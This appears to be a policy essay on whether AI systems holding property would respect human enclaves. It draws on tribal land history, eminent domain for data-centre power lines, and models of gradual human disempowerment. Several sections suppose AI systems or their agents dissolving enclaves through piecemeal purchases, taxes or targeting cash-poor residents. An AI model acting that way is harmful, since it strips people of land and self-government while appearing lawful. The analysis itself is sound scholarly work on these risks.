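An enclave has more to fear from AI systems taking part of its property than from their taking all of it. Assadi's argument gives them a reason not to take everything, but he agreed with Filan that taking part of a group's property can benefit the taker. Under Jefferson's plan, a tribe loses most of its land at a price the buyer chooses, and in return it gets a promise about the rest. The Cherokee did roughly what Jefferson wanted, but settlers moved onto their remaining land, and within a generation the government had stopped honouring the promise.

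Jackson's breach also raises doubt about which owners a breach frightens. In Assadi's account, other tribes stopped trusting the United States. White landowners and investors carried on as before because they did not expect the government to treat them like the Cherokee, and they did the same after Congress took the Black Hills in 1877. AI systems would restrain themselves for the reason Assadi gives only if they regarded people as owners like themselves.

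### What other owners learn from a paid taking

Assadi writes mainly about total expropriation. An AI that sees people lose their property without compensation may fear for its own savings. If they receive full market value, it learns that it would be paid too, which should reassure any owner that holds its assets for income. The federal government can already condemn land in Alaska if it pays, and investors in Ohio do not panic when it does.

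AI systems could therefore respect property in Assadi's sense and still dissolve an enclave. For example, if they bought a tenth of the remaining territory every ten years at full price, about 35% would be left after a century, and no single purchase would look like an attack on property in general.

### Forced sales for data centres' power lines

A semi-coerced sale can happen without an AI buyer. In 2026 the utility Georgia Power was acquiring land for a 35-mile transmission line across four counties. According to *My childhood home is being taken* (Hong, 2026), the project involves more than 300 parcels and would mean demolishing nearly 30 homes. The company estimates that 70% to 80% of the line's power will help serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026), though a company representative could not confirm that figure to Hong.

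Georgia Power says its offers start at 125% of appraised value. It says it uses eminent domain in less than 1% of its land deals and had done so only five times in the past year, never against a home. This low rate is weak evidence that owners are willing to sell, because they negotiate knowing that the company can go to court if they refuse, and that threat may be why it rarely has to. "We don't have a choice in this," said Ansley Brown, whose mother owned one of the houses. Her mother later reached an agreement on undisclosed terms.

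Owners can argue in court that a power line for data centres is not a public use, but utilities usually win. Walayat (2026), in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*, explains that the highest courts of South Dakota and Vermont upheld takings for lines that gave customers in the state some power and a more reliable grid. Mississippi's highest court rejected a taking in 1984 because the line would have run into Louisiana without helping anyone in Mississippi. A line built mainly for data centres will usually help some households in the state too, so requiring a local benefit offers owners little protection. In an economy run by AI systems, judges would also have to decide whether a benefit to AI systems counts as a public benefit.

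Pennsylvania landowners facing new power lines from the utility PPL want different things. Fortune (2026) quotes one opponent: "There's no amount of money for me." The state's Farm Bureau, which has sided with farmers against another PPL line, supports a bill that would make utilities compensate owners more fully, as Columbia Gorge News reported. Guaranteed full compensation would give the Farm Bureau what it is asking for but would not help the owner who doesn't want to sell.

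### Whether trade would protect an enclave

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm, but for a different reason than Assadi. They model people and advanced AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does best by disabling it, even though both would be better off at peace. Repeated small trades change this because a side that attacked would lose all its future gains from trade. For example, people could supply computing power and AI systems could supply cures for diseases.

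Salib and Goldstein do not think humans and AI systems could just agree not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking the agreement. They are also doubtful about rights that only protect their holder, such as a right for AI systems not to be shut down. The other side loses whatever the holder gains from such a right, and people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems became more capable.

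A guaranteed enclave has the same weakness with the roles reversed. Its residents would hold land that the AI economy could use, and the side promising to leave them there would be the one growing stronger.

Trade helps people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could last a long time because of comparative advantage. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs will leave a $5-an-hour inspection job to a person, even if it could do the inspection better. But comparative advantage guarantees only that the person can earn something. If her rent rises to $10 for every hour she works, her $5 wage will not cover it. An employer that wants her labour also does not need her to keep her territory, since she could do the same job while living elsewhere. Assadi's argument, if it works, would protect even people who had nothing to sell.

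### Governments and owners that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets have served people fairly well because both have depended on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if they could still vote.

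The history of tribal claims gives this some support. Native Americans' war service helped persuade Congress to create the Indian Claims Commission, and a senator won Fort Berthold its second payment. Residents of an enclave might be unable to serve in an army or appeal to a senator. But the Sioux won their 1980 award when they were few and very poor, so courts sometimes enforce a debt to people the government could safely ignore.

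In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but have less and less influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

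People who own capital might still lose their influence. Europe's landed aristocracies owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began, and they controlled politics as well. Over the next century or two they became a minor force, even in many countries where nobody confiscated their estates. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to the people who founded and ran them. Human investors could have similar trouble buying into new AI companies before they grow. If people start out owning the whole economy and keep 90% of their share through each wave of growth, they own less than half after seven waves. They might also have little control over what they still own, since managers usually know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

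Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In the model, the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero even if AI systems respect human property and both humans and AI systems keep accumulating capital. The paper adds that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals.

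### When land prices outrun the payment

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company takes an enclave's land and pays its full market value of 100. The residents put the money in a fund that earns 5% a year and spend none of it. Meanwhile, AI companies compete for sites, and the price of equivalent land rises by 15% a year.

| Years after the taking | Value of the fund | Price of equivalent land | Share of that land the fund could buy |
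|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 163 | 405 | 40% |
| 20 | 265 | 1,637 | 16% |

The payment equaled the price of the land on the day the residents received it. But if they live on the fund's income, the fund stays at 100 and after ten years can buy only about a quarter of the land. A community that takes that long to find a new site, or to settle who should get the money, can no longer replace what it lost.

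Such a wide gap would be unusual in a well-informed market. If buyers expected land to rise by 15% a year while other investments earned 5%, they would bid up the price of land at once, and the enclave would receive much more than 100. The illustration fits a boom that surprises buyers, or an appraiser who relies on sales from before the boom. It also fits a community whose trustee invests its money only in very safe securities, as the US government does with the Black Hills fund.

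The residents could instead invest in the AI economy. If their fund also earned 15% a year, it would reach 405 after ten years and could buy as much land as they had lost. This could make up for the lost wealth, provided that the residents control the fund and can buy shares in the companies that grow. But someone would still have to sell them suitable land. A private seller also cannot pass on the power to make laws, as the Oneida learned in 2005, so the residents might be rich but live under someone else's government.

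An enclave could also lose its land without any taking. Suppose the residents hold land worth 100 and have an income of 10, and the outside government taxes land at 2% of its market value. The tax starts at 2, a fifth of their income. If land rises by 15% a year and their income by 5%, the tax exceeds their whole income in the 18th year. They would have to start selling land well before then, and each sale would be legally voluntary.

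Supporters of land taxes like that they push land towards its most productive use. In an AI economy, the owner of a flat with room for several hundred server racks might owe tax as if the racks were there. A guarantee of compensation would not help her, because nobody would have taken her property. An enclave would need a tax exemption like the one for tribal trust land.

### Who would set the price and enforce it

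An AI appraiser might be more consistent than the experts who disagreed widely about the value of the Pawnee's land, but it would still need instructions about what to measure. If it used sales outside the enclave, it would value the territory as a site for machines. If it followed the Australian approach to cultural loss, the award would depend on what the wider society considered fair, and AI systems might make up most of that society.

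Enforcing the guarantee requires a court that the payer does not control. The United States owed the Western Shoshone compensation and was also their trustee, and Paraguay obeyed an international court about five years late. Salib and Goldstein's fear that nobody would be left to sue concerns a war. It is less serious here because courts, and other owners who use them, would remain after one enclave was taken.

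An AI economy would probably have fast and reliable courts for ordinary contracts, since AI systems would need them to trade with one another. An enclave should therefore have its guarantee written as an ordinary contract that the same courts enforce. If the judges ignored it, every AI with a contract would have reason to worry, which is the kind of fear Assadi relies on. A special tribunal for human claims would be easier to underfund, or to limit to awarding money, as Congress limited the Indian Claims Commission.

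The guarantee also depends on who can change it. Ordinary statutes ended the protections of the Sioux and the Klamath. A constitutional guarantee like the one behind the Cowichan's title is safer, but people can amend constitutions, and AI systems might have votes or pay for political campaigns. An amendment that replaced an enclave's veto with a right to full payment would worry few other owners, because the residents would still be paid.

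### Bargaining through AI agents

AI agents may weaken the holdout argument for forced sales. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for a British government agency, writes that AI is "collapsing" the cost of finding people to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing them. Economists make a similar forecast in *The Coasean Singularity*. Both draw on Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining cost little.

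Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies the idea to land, among other things. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) Each homeowner has an AI agent that knows her preferences, and a developer's agent must find a price that every homeowner accepts. To stop one homeowner from holding out for an excessive price, the homeowners can pool their agents in a "bargaining club". Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

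An owner can gain by inflating her figure. Krier argues that nobody does, because all the owners receive the same price and an inflated figure may prevent the sale. But somebody's minimum has to set the common price, and she has reason to raise it if she thinks the developer can afford more. In the earlier example, 100 households would each leave for $330,000, and the developer would pay up to $50 million. If one household enters $400,000, all of them receive $400,000 and the sale goes through at $40 million. If it enters $600,000, there is no sale.

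AI agents could make voluntary purchases much easier, and a government has less need to force a sale if the buyer and owners can agree quickly. Calabresi and Melamed's example of a park planned on land with 1,000 owners would be a weaker case for a liability rule if the owners' agents could negotiate the sale in an afternoon.

Agents could also help a buyer break up an enclave. They could negotiate with every resident separately at almost no cost, work out which residents were short of money and buy from them first. As in the example of the ten households, a few early sales might then persuade the rest to leave. A bargaining club would prevent this only if its members could not make private deals.

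Krier would reduce the voting weight of owners who ask too much, or charge them a fee based on the price they claim, which poses a further risk to an enclave. With an annual fee of 2%, a community that priced its land at 1,000 would owe 20 a year, even if the market value were 100, and a community that thought its land was beyond price could not honestly name any figure. Krier does allow some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, to be made by equal vote instead of going to the highest bidder. He also says that deciding who holds which rights at the start is a constitutional choice, because it affects who ends up rich and what people can afford to refuse; a poor farmer, for example, may sell cheaply to a factory because he needs cash.

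He admits that agents would still need courts, and that a sovereign can always break its promises. He hopes that a public record of every price would make expropriation politically damaging, but the treaties with the Sioux and the Seneca were also public, and the United States still took land from both.

### Five designs for an enclave

| Design | What it would protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
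| Veto | The community's power to refuse any offer | The stronger power may be able to repeal it |
| Inalienable land | The territory, even if residents want to sell | It traps people who need the money |
| Collective vote | The community against piecemeal buyouts | It binds the minority |
| Payment in land | A territory, if the power to govern comes with it | Comparable land may not exist |
| Payment in shares | Wealth that can grow with the AI economy | It provides no territory |

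Only the veto and the collective vote let the community itself decide whether to give up its land. A veto would have to bind the legislature as well as private buyers, unlike the Winnebago's, and also cover taxes high enough to force a sale.

Assadi's reasoning suggests that the veto would last longer if AI systems had one too. An AI might never want to sell the computers it runs on, whatever their market value. If the same rule protected those computers and the enclave from forced purchase, abolishing it would threaten both, whereas a veto held only by people could be abolished without alarming any AI. But a general veto would let any AI that owned property block a road or a power line, so AI systems might not agree to it.

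A collective vote works better if it keeps some of the protection of inalienable land. The enclave's constitution could forbid individual sales and allow the community to sell only if three-quarters of adults agreed in two votes held several years apart. The delay would give residents time to see whether a temporary shortage of money was driving the sale. The ballot would have to include the option of keeping the territory as it was, an option the Klamath never had. A common fund could pay departing members in instalments.

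Payment in land could not replace a burial ground, but it would avoid the problem of rising prices, because a community that receives equivalent land on the day of the taking does not have to buy it later. The new land should have the same legal status as the old, as Article 28 of the UN Declaration proposes, and the residents should be able to inspect and refuse it before they move. Otherwise the taker could offer remote land that no AI company wanted, and take that as well if it later became valuable.

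Payment in shares is the best protection against falling behind the AI economy. Growiec and colleagues recommend giving everyone a stake in capital, because its value rises automatically with the economy. They say these stakes should be non-transferable, since transfers would undo the reduction in inequality. Shares in computers and robots would probably protect an enclave better than shares in software. In Growiec and colleagues' model, once AI can do all essential work, hardware is the scarce resource and its owners receive almost all income.

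An enclave would get more from such shares if it held them in common while it still had its land. Its income would then be more likely to keep pace with land prices and taxes, and poverty would be less likely to force a sale. If it received the shares only after a taking, its members would have the income but no territory to govern.
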